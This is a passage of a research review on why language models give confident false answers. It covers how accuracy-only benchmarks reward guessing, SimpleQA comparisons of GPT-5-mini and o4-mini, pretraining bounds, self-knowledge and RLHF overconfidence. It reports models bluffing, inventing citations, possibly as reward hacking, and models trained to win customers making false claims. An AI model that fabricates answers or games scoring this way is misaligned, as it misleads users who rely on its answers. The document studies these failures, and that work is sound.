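The last two matter most for AI. Observation 1 describes the best policy for a test-taker who knows the rules and wants points. It doesn't imply that a language model will follow that policy, so the argument needs another reason to expect models to guess.

The proof shows that accuracy scoring favors guessing, but not by how much. A blind guess on a question with four options scores a quarter of a point on average. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that guessing on open-ended tests raises a model's score only if the model has some information about the answer. For example, a random patch has almost no chance of fixing a software bug. The incentive should therefore be strongest on multiple-choice tests and on questions where a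 model knows enough to narrow down the possibilities.

### How ten influential benchmarks treat "I don't know"

The effect of binary marking depends on how many important tests use it, so Kalai and colleagues looked at four leaderboards in June 2025. Two of them, the Capabilities leaderboard of HELM (a Stanford evaluation project) and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, collect existing tests. HELM used five tests and the Open LLM Leaderboard six, with three in common, for a total of eight different tests. The other two leaderboards, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on a test of their own.

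| Benchmark | Task | Marking | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Questions across many subjects | Multiple choice | HELM, Open LLM |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Multiple choice | HELM, Open LLM |
| IFEval | Writing that must follow exact instructions | Automatic check of each instruction | HELM, Open LLM |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Language model compares answer with key | HELM |
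| WildBench | Requests from real users | Language model gives 1 to 10 | HELM |
| BBH | 23 varied tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | Open LLM |
| MATH (level 5) | Competition mathematics | Language model compares answer with key | Open LLM |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | Multiple choice | Open LLM |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 software problems from GitHub | Patch passes tests or fails | Its own |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert questions | Multiple choice or comparison with key | Its own |

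WildBench is the only one of these benchmarks where "I don't know" might earn any credit. Under its instructions, the marker gives 3 or 4 points to a poor response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues reason that an abstention would probably get 3 or 4, which is more than a nonsensical answer gets (1 or 2) but less than a useful-looking answer with invented facts. They based this on the instructions and didn't test how the marker scores abstentions.

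Automatic grading can add to the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, so a wrong bluff can still earn a point.

The review is small, and its sample isn't random. HELM alone contains hundreds of tests, including BBQ, and some accept "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues focused on the most prominent leaderboards, which is reasonable for an argument about incentives. They note that Google reported results on several of these tests in its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as OpenAI has for its own models. Ravikumar finds the same marking in four older benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K). These date from 2019 to 2021, so they show that the practice is long-standing but not how common it is now.

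Tests of AI agents, which take actions with software tools, have similar rules. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to edit a database but doesn't know which record to change. AgentBench compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so an agent that guesses the right record scores the same as one that checked first. WebArena limits the number of steps, so an agent that stops to verify something may run out of steps and score nothing. The paper also cites Kapoor and colleagues, who found that graders of web agents gave a zero both to an agent that abstained and to one that leaked a user's credit card details.

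However, doing nothing doesn't always score zero. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite another study in which an agent that returned empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, higher than GPT-4o. This was due to a grading flaw, not a reward for admitting ignorance, but it means the assumptions behind Observation 1 need checking for each test.

### Why one hallucination test may not be enough

Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a test that penalizes false answers would be enough to stop models from guessing. They contrast guessing with some models' habit of opening too many replies with the word "Certainly." A single test could fix that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's score on anything else. Abstaining, however, lowers a model's score on every test with binary marking, so a developer who trains a model to admit ignorance might raise its score on the new test but lower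 it on many others.

In OpenAI's post on the preprint, Kalai and colleagues say more bluntly that a good hallucination test has little effect against hundreds of accuracy tests. They also quote Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that hallucination benchmarks had "struggled to gain traction."

How far this holds depends on how a leaderboard weights its scores. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks models by an index that combines nine evaluations, including AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions. In version 5.0.1, accuracy on those questions counts for 10% of the index and a low hallucination rate for 5%. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those where it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. In version 4, VentureBeat reported, accuracy and hallucination rate each counted for 6.25%, so accuracy has gained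 weight relative to hallucination.

Even so, a 5% weight can be enough to make guessing a bad policy on this test. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to half of the questions and would be right on 10% of its guesses. Guessing on all of them raises its accuracy by 5 percentage points, which adds half a point to an index out of 100. It also raises the hallucination rate from 0% to 100%, which subtracts 5 points. A model that abstained on obscure facts and answered everything else would score well above one that always guessed.

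The argument is stronger if caution spreads from one kind of task to another. The rest of the index is mostly pass-or-fail tasks, where giving up scores zero. If a more cautious model lost an average of about 5.3 percentage points across that other 95% of the index, the loss would cancel the 5 points it gained for not hallucinating. A hallucination test can therefore change the incentive for factual questions without changing it for every task. Many leaderboards have no hallucination test, so nothing in their scoring offsets the reward for guessing.

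### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and developers often report accuracy on it as a headline result. Kalai and colleagues used it to compare GPT-5-mini with the older o4-mini. They first asked the questions without mentioning scoring, then asked them again, adding that only correct answers would earn credit and that the model should guess if unsure.

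| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini had the higher accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy. Both differences were statistically significant. So o4-mini originally scored higher because it guessed more often, and ranking the models by that score would have misled anyone who wanted to know which could answer more of the questions. OpenAI's earlier figures, from the GPT-5 documentation, had the same pattern. The newer model had an accuracy of 22% and an error rate of 26%, while o4-mini had an accuracy of 24% and an error rate of 75%.

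A very small error penalty would have reversed the original ranking. The two models tie when

$$16.0 - 20.8L = 20.6 - 76.8L,$$

which gives $L \approx 0.08$. Any larger penalty puts GPT-5-mini ahead.

With the instruction, GPT-5-mini answered about 62% more of the test and got about 6% more of it right. If its other answers stayed much the same, only roughly one in eleven of the extra guesses was correct. Most of them were therefore bluffs in the sense used here, though the model had been instructed to guess.

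GPT-5-mini wasn't especially cautious even without the instruction, since only 43% of its answers were correct. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would have scored −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini would have scored −56.2, so a model that abstained on every question would have scored higher than both.

The comparison is good evidence that accuracy scoring can reward a model for guessing. It doesn't show why o4-mini guessed so much, because the two models differ in many ways and nobody retrained either one with only the scoring changed.

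### How guessing could spread without anyone intending it

Test scores affect how models behave because developers use them to choose training data and methods. A team might train one model on each of two datasets, one of which contains many examples of people admitting they don't know something, and then run the usual tests. If the model that learned to abstain scores a few points lower, the team drops that data, perhaps without checking how the two models handle uncertainty. Another team might then use the remaining data to compare two training algorithms in the same way. Each choice looks like an improvement in ability, but each can make the next model a little more willing to guess.

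The effect on scores could easily be large enough to notice. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on SimpleQA was about 6 percentage points lower when it was free to abstain than when it was told to guess. A team that saw accuracy drop that much after changing how it trained a model might well conclude that the change had damaged the model.

The steps of this argument have very different support:

| Step | Status |
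|---|---|
| Under binary marking, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining | Proved, given the assumptions above |
| Influential tests use binary marking | Observed in nine of ten benchmarks in mid-2025 |
| A model can lead on accuracy because it guesses more | Observed in one pair of models |
| Abstaining to avoid errors lowers accuracy | Observed for one technique in four models |
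| Developers choose data, methods and versions by these scores | Inferred, partly from the results they publish |
| Those choices make released models bluff more | Inferred |

Kalai and colleagues assert that developers "effectively" optimize scores throughout development, but they cite no records of such decisions. The claim is plausible, and three of them have seen model development from the inside. Still, the fact that developers publish a score doesn't show that they choose models by it. The preprint had even less evidence on this point. In a talk about the preprint, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical."

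In the same talk, Vempala also said that post-training "penalizes 'I don't know' as badly as errors." The benchmark review doesn't establish that, because it covers tests, not the rewards developers use in training. Ravikumar distinguishes between tests and training rewards. Changing how leaderboards score models would affect which models developers release, but it would affect training directly only where a benchmark also serves as training data. Developers can also train for honesty separately, and Ravikumar credits this with narrowing the gap in released models.

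Some evidence suggests that selection for accuracy is weaker than the argument implies. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, and this happened while accuracy tests dominated. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, even though the newer model scored lower on SimpleQA. Accuracy scoring may have slowed the decline in hallucinations without stopping it.

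If released models do tend to guess, leaderboards may not be the only cause, because developers have other reasons to prefer models that always answer. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note that companies commonly judge their agents by how many tasks they complete and how few turns they take. An agent that stops to ask questions looks worse on both measures, even when the questions are necessary. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also cite evidence that human raters tend to prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that models learn this preference in training.

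## The case that scoring explains only part of the problem

Some causes of false answers would remain even if every benchmark penalized errors. Raters would still prefer confident answers, and pretraining would still teach models to produce plausible text whether or not it is true. A model that can't identify which of its answers are doubtful also can't reliably abstain when it should, however heavily a test penalizes mistakes.

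### False answers that start in pretraining

Russ Abbott argues in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI* that developers train language models to produce fluent text, and that nothing in the training data labels a statement as true or false. He compares a model to a 3D printer, which makes finely detailed objects but which nobody would expect to judge whether an object suits its purpose. In his view, a proposal to change the penalties for errors rests on a misunderstanding of what the models are for.

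Kalai and colleagues agree that false answers begin in pretraining, and they prove it by linking the task of writing text to the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid.

Take all the plausible texts of some kind, such as statements of people's birthdays, and divide them into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Then make a quiz in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every text. Count its verdict as "valid" if that probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and as "error" otherwise. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of the quiz it gets wrong (iiv stands for "is it valid") and $\text{err}$ the share of errors in the text it generates. Kalai and colleagues prove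 that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

A model can get a quiz question wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text. If it accepts an error, it also generates that error with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice the error's $1/(2|E|)$ share of the quiz. If it rejects valid texts, it has given them less probability than their actual frequency, and most of the missing probability must have gone to errors.

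That last step requires $\delta$ to be small. $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and how often those texts occur in the training data, which is a different sense of miscalibration from the one used so far. Pretraining tends to close this gap because, while it exists, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions. The term $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates.

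A model that can't tell false birthdays from correct ones will also produce false ones. A model could avoid every error by always answering "I don't know", but pretraining rewards predicting ordinary text, and such a model would be very bad at that.

For facts with no pattern behind them, a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once, called the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of this bound that didn't account for prompts or abstentions.

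The trouble is with facts the model has never seen. It might memorize the once-seen facts, but their number indicates how many others it has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are for people whose birthday comes up only once. By Turing's estimate, the next mention has about a 20% chance of being about someone new. The model has no information about that person's birthday, but if it states dates as often as its training text does, it will state one anyway and almost certainly be wrong.

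*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025), published in *PNAS* in February 2026, begins by testing this relationship in bigram models, which choose each word based only on the previous one. Each model learned from a sample of 10,000 facts about films and then generated 10,000 statements. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the sample rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate can stay below that share because the bound subtracts miscalibration from it, and miscalibration also rose.

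They then fine-tuned four small transformers (the type of network behind current chatbots) on invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once. Deliberately making calibration worse could also help. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut one model's hallucination rate by about 40%, probably because the model then kept to facts it had learned well. Late repetition increased hallucinations in two other models, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%.

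The experiments support the predicted direction of the effect. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because they used far smaller models and measured hallucination in free writing rather than in answers to questions. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal.

Some false answers have a different origin. Books and articles are usually mentioned several times, in reference lists and on authors' web pages, so few of them should appear only once in the training data. Yet models are known for inventing citations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores such facts less reliably than a database would. They explain miscounted letters in a similar way. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it wrongly answered 2 or 3 each time. Models process text in chunks that are usually longer than a letter, which makes counting letters hard.

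A finished chatbot still doesn't have to bluff. The bound applies to models that match the frequencies in their training text, and Kalai and colleagues expect good post-training to break that match by teaching a model to abstain when it doesn't know a date. Since abstaining is always possible, incentives can still determine whether a model guesses when pretraining leaves it uncertain. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) responds that a model that abstains still fails the task, because its picture of the world is incomplete. That is a good reason to give models search tools, but a model that admits it doesn't know is not bluffing.

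### Whether a model can tell what it knows

Some critics deny that abstaining is a real option. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, which they call a "structural rebuttal" of OpenAI's thesis, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that a transformer always has to produce a next word and has no mechanism for withholding one. They say its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, so a low probability doesn't mean the model is aware that it doesn't know. Rewarding abstention, they argue, would only teach the model to reproduce "I don't know" in contexts that resemble its training examples. They cite their own experiments, in which a system gave no false answers when an external program, the "Licensing Oracle", checked each claim against a structured body of facts and blocked any that failed.

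Those experiments show that an external check can work where it has the relevant facts. They don't rule out that a model could do some of that checking internally. A transformer can produce "I don't know" like any other sequence of words, so the main question is whether anything inside the model tracks when that answer is appropriate.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is on by default and makes the model respond that it lacks the information to answer. When a question is about a familiar subject, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, internal features for known entities switch the circuit off, and Claude answers. Claude declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. But when the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude quite consistently claimed that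 Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen without intervention if Claude recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. The familiar name can switch off the default circuit, and Claude then makes up a plausible answer.

This is evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that transformers have no such mechanism, but it supports a milder version of their argument, because a model can recognize a name without knowing the answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can use a circuit like this without examining its own internal states. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

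Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, measured how well models judge whether they can answer a question. They used AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random question it gets right than to a random one it gets wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. In one family of models, AUROC was 0.52 for the smallest and 0.82 for the largest.

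Teaching the seven models new facts made all of them more accurate but made six worse at judging themselves, as measured by AUROC. On one set of trivia questions, a mid-sized model's accuracy on the facts it had studied rose from 68% to 87%, while its AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.46, slightly worse than chance. When Fu and colleagues then trained this judgment directly, AUROC ended above its original level in all seven models. It therefore seems that developers can train self-knowledge and that other training can damage it.

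However, such training may teach less than the scores suggest. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten fairly small models to estimate their chance of getting a multiple-choice question right before answering it. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training, but this was measured from the models' internal activations, not from what they wrote. The estimates tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions they tracked how strongly the model favored one option. When a model reliably chose the same wrong option, its estimate was much too high.

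This is a bigger problem for avoiding errors in general than for avoiding bluffs. Bluffs tend to change from one attempt to the next, so a model that can detect its own inconsistency could avoid many of them, but not its confident mistakes.

Abstaining also sacrifices correct answers when a model can't reliably tell which of its answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

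They find that AUROC on realistic factual questions usually falls between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a model at 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At 0.85 the loss would still be about 28%, and it would become negligible only at 0.95 or above. They call this loss a "utility tax" and argue that developers are often unwilling to accept it.

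Whether caution improves a model's score depends on the scoring. On a 100-question test, the simulated model would get 75 right if it answered everything and 36 right if it were cautious enough to reach the 5% target. Under binary marking, caution therefore lowers its score by 39 points. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, answering everything still scores higher, at 50 points compared with at most 34 for caution. With a three-point penalty, answering everything scores 0 and caution scores at least 21. The worse a model is at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, the larger the penalty must be for caution to score higher.

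A penalty alone may not be enough. Kalai and colleagues offered four frontier models 75% or 90% credit for abstaining, equivalent to an error penalty of 3 or 9. All four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The models may have overestimated their chances of being right or not followed the rule closely enough, but we can't tell which from the scores.

### Raters and users who prefer confident answers

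After pretraining, developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Its scores then serve as the reward.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined the human comparisons behind this kind of training and found that people were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. The models it tested seldom volunteered doubt. When prompted to express their confidence, they got an average of 47% of their confident answers wrong. In experiments, users relied heavily on the models' answers with or without expressions of certainty.

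In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) prompted models to give a confidence score with each answer and found that RLHF tends to make models overstate their confidence. The reward models were part of the cause. They favored high confidence scores regardless of the answer's quality, so a model could earn a higher reward by expressing more confidence in a wrong answer. Yona and colleagues cite other evidence that pretrained models' internal confidence is well calibrated and that post-training makes it less so.

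Kalai and colleagues can reply that raters' preferences are an incentive too, since a rater who prefers a confident error to an honest "I don't know" is scoring answers in much the same way as a benchmark. The general idea that models do what they are rewarded for would still hold, but the case against accuracy benchmarks in particular would be weaker, because correcting the benchmarks wouldn't change what raters like. Kalai and colleagues also note that human feedback has reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

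Users may also want decisive answers, which gives developers a commercial reason to avoid hedging. Yona and colleagues suggest flagging only the doubtful part of a reply, such as one date or one line of code, which would leave most of the answer intact.

### Predictions that could separate the explanations

The explanations are compatible, but they differ on what should happen if developers changed one thing and left everything else alone.

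| Change | If scoring is the main cause | If another cause matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize errors in training and tests | The model abstains when unsure, and most bluffs disappear | Poor self-knowledge: many errors remain, or the model withholds many right answers |
| Repeat rare facts in the training data | The model still guesses whenever it doesn't know | Pretraining: false answers become much rarer |
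| Improve self-knowledge but keep binary marking | The model still guesses, because guessing costs nothing | Poor self-knowledge: the model admits ignorance more often |
| Have raters reward admissions of doubt but keep the benchmarks | Little changes | Human preference: stated confidence falls |

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) used 900 questions about law, science and medicine to try to distinguish whether models invent citations because they can't recall a real source or because training rewards invention. Some questions concerned well-known sources, some concerned obscure but real ones, and some had no correct source. A model probably can't recall the obscure sources and certainly can't recall nonexistent ones. Naboulsi reasoned that if inability were the whole explanation, models should invent citations about equally often for the obscure-source and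 no-source questions. If training rewarded invention, the rates should differ, and post-training should raise them most where the incentive to invent a source is strongest.

Across twelve versions of open-weight models, from pretrained to fully post-trained, post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Pretraining alone doesn't easily explain this increase, although part of it may come from post-trained models giving more citations in general. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in most of the pretrained ones. A simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed, ranked the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

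But the increase wasn't concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted, even after three more versions were added to the sample. This is only weak evidence against the incentive explanation, because a model that can recall neither an obscure source nor a nonexistent one has little basis for treating them differently, whatever its training rewarded. The post-trained models may also have invented citations because they were following the instruction to provide some. Naboulsi's verdict on whether the reward is to blame is "possibly, but not proven". Proving it would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

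## Does ranking add anything to what right-or-wrong marking already rewards?

In a contest between people, the person who wants the prize also chooses how much risk to take. On an AI leaderboard, the developer competes for rank, but a training process adjusts the model, and the model answers the questions. For each of these three, the studies of people suggest asking whether its payoff depends on rank, whether it has information about its current rank, and whether it can choose to take more risk.

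| Possible gambler | Does its payoff depend on rank? | Can it see its position? | Can it choose to gamble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Partly, through publicity, customers and investment | Yes | Indirectly, through training data, rewards and the version it releases |
| Standard training, such as GRPO | No, only on whether answers are right | No | No, it reinforces whatever earned a reward |
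| Model taking a test | No | Only if the prompt describes the contest | Yes, by answering or abstaining |

Only the developer comes close to meeting all three conditions. If ranking adds to bluffing, it probably does so through developers' decisions.

### A free guess needs no taste for risk

Suppose a model knows 20 of the answers on a 100-question test and has a 25% chance of being right on each of the other 80. Under binary marking, guessing on those 80 adds $80 \times 0.25 = 20$ points on average. If the guesses are independent, the standard deviation is

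$$\sqrt{80 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 3.9.$$

The guesser will therefore usually gain between 12 and 28 points. Even a very cautious test-taker would guess, because the worst outcome, getting all 80 wrong, has a probability of about one in ten billion and still gives the same score as abstaining.

Adding a ranking doesn't change whether a contestant should guess. A guess that can't lower a contestant's score can't lower its rank either, so the leader and the contestant in last place should both answer everything. Heavy guessing on an accuracy leaderboard is therefore not evidence for the economic view.

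Ranking can still affect which answer a model gives. Suppose two models are on the last question and one is a point behind. Both assign answer A a 40% chance of being right and answer B a 30% chance. If the leader picks A, the trailing model can't catch up by also picking A, but picking B gives it a 30% chance of a tie. It should therefore pick B, even though B is less likely to be right. A trailing fund manager avoids holding the same shares as the leader for the same reason.

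Ranking can also make a developer care more about a small difference in accuracy. An extra percentage point could matter a lot to the developer if it separates first place from fifth, even if it matters little to users. In that case, ranking strengthens the incentive to guess that already exists under binary marking.

### When a losing guess can win a contest

Ranking matters more when models lose points for wrong answers. Suppose a model loses one point for each error and has a 40% chance of being right on each question it is unsure about. That is below the 50% threshold for answering, so it should abstain on those questions to maximize its expected score. But if it is two points behind a leader whose score is fixed, and only finishing strictly ahead counts as winning, it is certain to lose if it abstains.

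If it guesses on nine questions and gets $X$ right, its score changes by $X - (9 - X) = 2X - 9$. It needs to gain at least three points, so it needs at least six right answers:

$$\Pr[X \ge 6] = \sum_{j=6}^{9} \binom{9}{j}\, 0.4^j\, 0.6^{9-j} \approx 0.099.$$

Guessing gives the model about a 10% chance of winning but lowers its expected score by $9 \times (0.6 - 0.4) = 1.8$ points. Economists describe this kind of losing gamble.

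With three guesses, it would already have a 6.4% chance, though it would lose 0.6 points on average. The chance is highest at nine or eleven guesses, then falls because the expected loss grows faster than the spread in scores. With 101 guesses, the chance would be only about 1%.

The size of the gap makes a large difference:

| Points behind | Guesses that give the best chance | Chance of winning | Expected cost in points |
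|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 18% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 9 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 24 | 2% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 49 | 0.2% | 9.8 |

A longer test also makes the gamble less useful. A two-point gap on a 100-question test becomes a 20-point gap on a 1,000-question test, but the spread from luck grows only with the square root of the number of guesses. Even with the best number of guesses, the model would win less than once in 30,000 tries.

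These figures assume that the guesses are independent. If all nine depend on the same unknown fact, they will be right or wrong together. Guessing still lowers the expected score by 1.8 points, but the chance of winning rises from 10% to 40%. Errors shared with the leader have the opposite effect, because if both models guess the same way on the same questions, the gap between their scores stays the same.

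The top entries on a real leaderboard are often close enough for luck to decide their order. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the SWE-bench software test. Two tied for first with 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew new samples from the tasks and ranked the entries again. They estimated that the top score was inflated by 0.9 percentage points, because the entry that comes first tends to be lucky as well as good. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. They also found that the test couldn't reliably separate the 13 entries in the leading group.

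That luck comes from which tasks are on the test, and it would exist even if no model guessed. Blind guessing would also gain a developer very little on a software test. The study shows that the gaps are small enough for a gamble to matter, but it doesn't show that anyone gambles.

### Why GRPO is not a contest for rank

In GRPO, a right answer gets the same reward whether the other answers to the same question are right or wrong. GRPO compares each answer with the others only by using the group's average reward as a baseline. If two of eight answers are right, both get the same credit, and neither can do better by beating the other.

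*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives what several of these algorithms maximize. The basic REINFORCE algorithm maximizes the average across questions of $p$, the model's chance of answering correctly. GRPO maximizes something close to the average of $\arcsin(\sqrt{p})$. Because that function always rises with $p$, the best policy for any single question is still the one most likely to be right. The function affects only how much weight training gives to different questions.

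*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives how an idealized GRPO update changes a model. For a given question, the update shifts probability toward right answers, treating all right answers alike and all wrong answers alike. It gives no bonus for an exceptional answer, unlike a contest that awards a prize to the winner.

Researchers who want training to be risk-seeking have to modify the algorithm. For example, *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a parameter to GRPO that sets how strongly training favors high rewards over the average reward.

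Other methods do rank a model's attempts. *ArenaRL* (2026) runs a tournament among attempts at an open-ended task. The best attempt earns a reward of 1, the worst earns 0, and the rest are spaced evenly between. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) tests a similar method as a baseline, rewarding each attempt by the share of its pairwise comparisons that it wins.

These rewards depend on rank but don't concentrate the prize at the top. With evenly spaced rewards, an attempt's expected reward is its chance of beating one randomly chosen rival, however many rivals there are. The incentive to gamble is therefore the same as in a two-player contest, and much weaker than in a winner-take-all contest among ten.

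### Pass@k pays for variety

Some training does reward spread directly. A common measure in mathematics and coding is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt independently has a chance $p$ of being right,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a model's evidence makes one answer 40% likely, another 30% and a third 20%. If it always gives the first answer, it has a 40% chance of being right, whether it gets one attempt or three. If it gives each answer once over three attempts, its average accuracy per attempt falls to 30%, but the chance that one of the three is right rises to 90%. The second policy therefore scores higher on pass@3, even though it is worse for someone who reads only one answer.

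Likewise, with three attempts at an unknown birthday, guessing three different dates is three times as likely to include the right one as repeating the same date, and abstaining wastes an attempt. A model that maximized pass@3 would therefore give the kind of changing, specific answers that suggest bluffing.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, trained two models on mathematics problems, either for single-attempt accuracy or for pass@8:

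| Model | Trained for | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | One attempt | 22.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Pass@8 | 20.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One attempt | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pass@8 | 48.6% | 61.9% |

Both models became slightly worse on a single attempt and clearly better over sixteen. Walder and Karkhanis give a simpler example, in which the reward rises as a number approaches 1 and drops to zero beyond it. With more attempts (a larger $k$), the best policy aims closer to 1, because one success makes up for several failures. They describe this policy as more "risk tolerant".

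Training for pass@k also gives more weight to hard questions. *RSPO* (risk-seeking policy optimization, 2025) weights each question by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, the rate at which pass@k rises with $p$, the model's chance of answering correctly in one attempt. For $k = 10$, a question the model gets right 5% of the time has a weight of 6.3, compared with 0.02 for one it gets right half the time. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how this can lower single-attempt accuracy. The same parameters handle every question, so an update that helps on hard questions can make the model worse on easy ones. In a small example constructed for the paper, a single training step raises pass@10 but lowers single-attempt accuracy.

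Walder and Karkhanis often got good results on both measures by lowering $k$ during training, so the loss isn't inevitable. Variety is also useful when a program can pick out the right answer, as it can with much code. The risk is that a developer trains for the best of many attempts and then gives users only one. These results come from problems marked right or wrong, so they don't show whether pass@k training makes models abstain less.

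### Models that know they are competing

Models can respond to rivals if someone tells them about the contest. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), seven models played a game in which companies race to develop AI and can move faster by taking risks. The models responded differently to being ahead or behind, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the state of the race or calculating expected payoffs. A model that appears to be gambling strategically may therefore have miscalculated.

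*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that aggressive play can help a model win. When models with different attitudes to risk played each other, GPT-5.4 won 30.8% of the time, while the more conservative Gemini and Qwen models won 8.1% and 12.1%. But a factual benchmark usually gives a model no information about its rivals.

The closest evidence that competition produces false statements comes from *Moloch's Bargain* by El and Zou (2025), who trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models sold more but also made claims that contradicted the product descriptions. On social media, their posts got more engagement but also contained more disinformation, such as an inflated death toll in a news story.

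El and Zou measured false claims, which are closer to bluffing than anything measured in the leaderboard studies. But their models weren't answering factual questions from memory. In the sales task, the model misrepresented a product description it had been given, so lack of knowledge wasn't the cause. The reward also came from an audience that might believe a false claim, whereas a false answer earns no points on an accuracy test.

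### Developers as contestants

Several studies treat developers as players in a contest and test whether leaderboards give them a reason to compete in ways that don't improve their models. None of these studies measures bluffing.

In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) model a contest between developers who can pay for extra training aimed at a particular benchmark. A developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of that training. Chen and colleagues ask whether the contest has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own choice.

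The argument starts with the weakest model. In equilibrium it can't overtake anyone, so its developer gains nothing from extra training for the benchmark and does none. The next-weakest model then stays ahead without extra training, so its developer stops too, and so on up to the leader. The only possible equilibrium is therefore one in which nobody trains for the benchmark. But if a higher rank is worth more than the training needed to overtake the next model, some developer will do that training, so no equilibrium exists. The incentive to overtake is strongest at the top in a winner-take-all contest, and at the cutoff when the top $k$ models share the reward.

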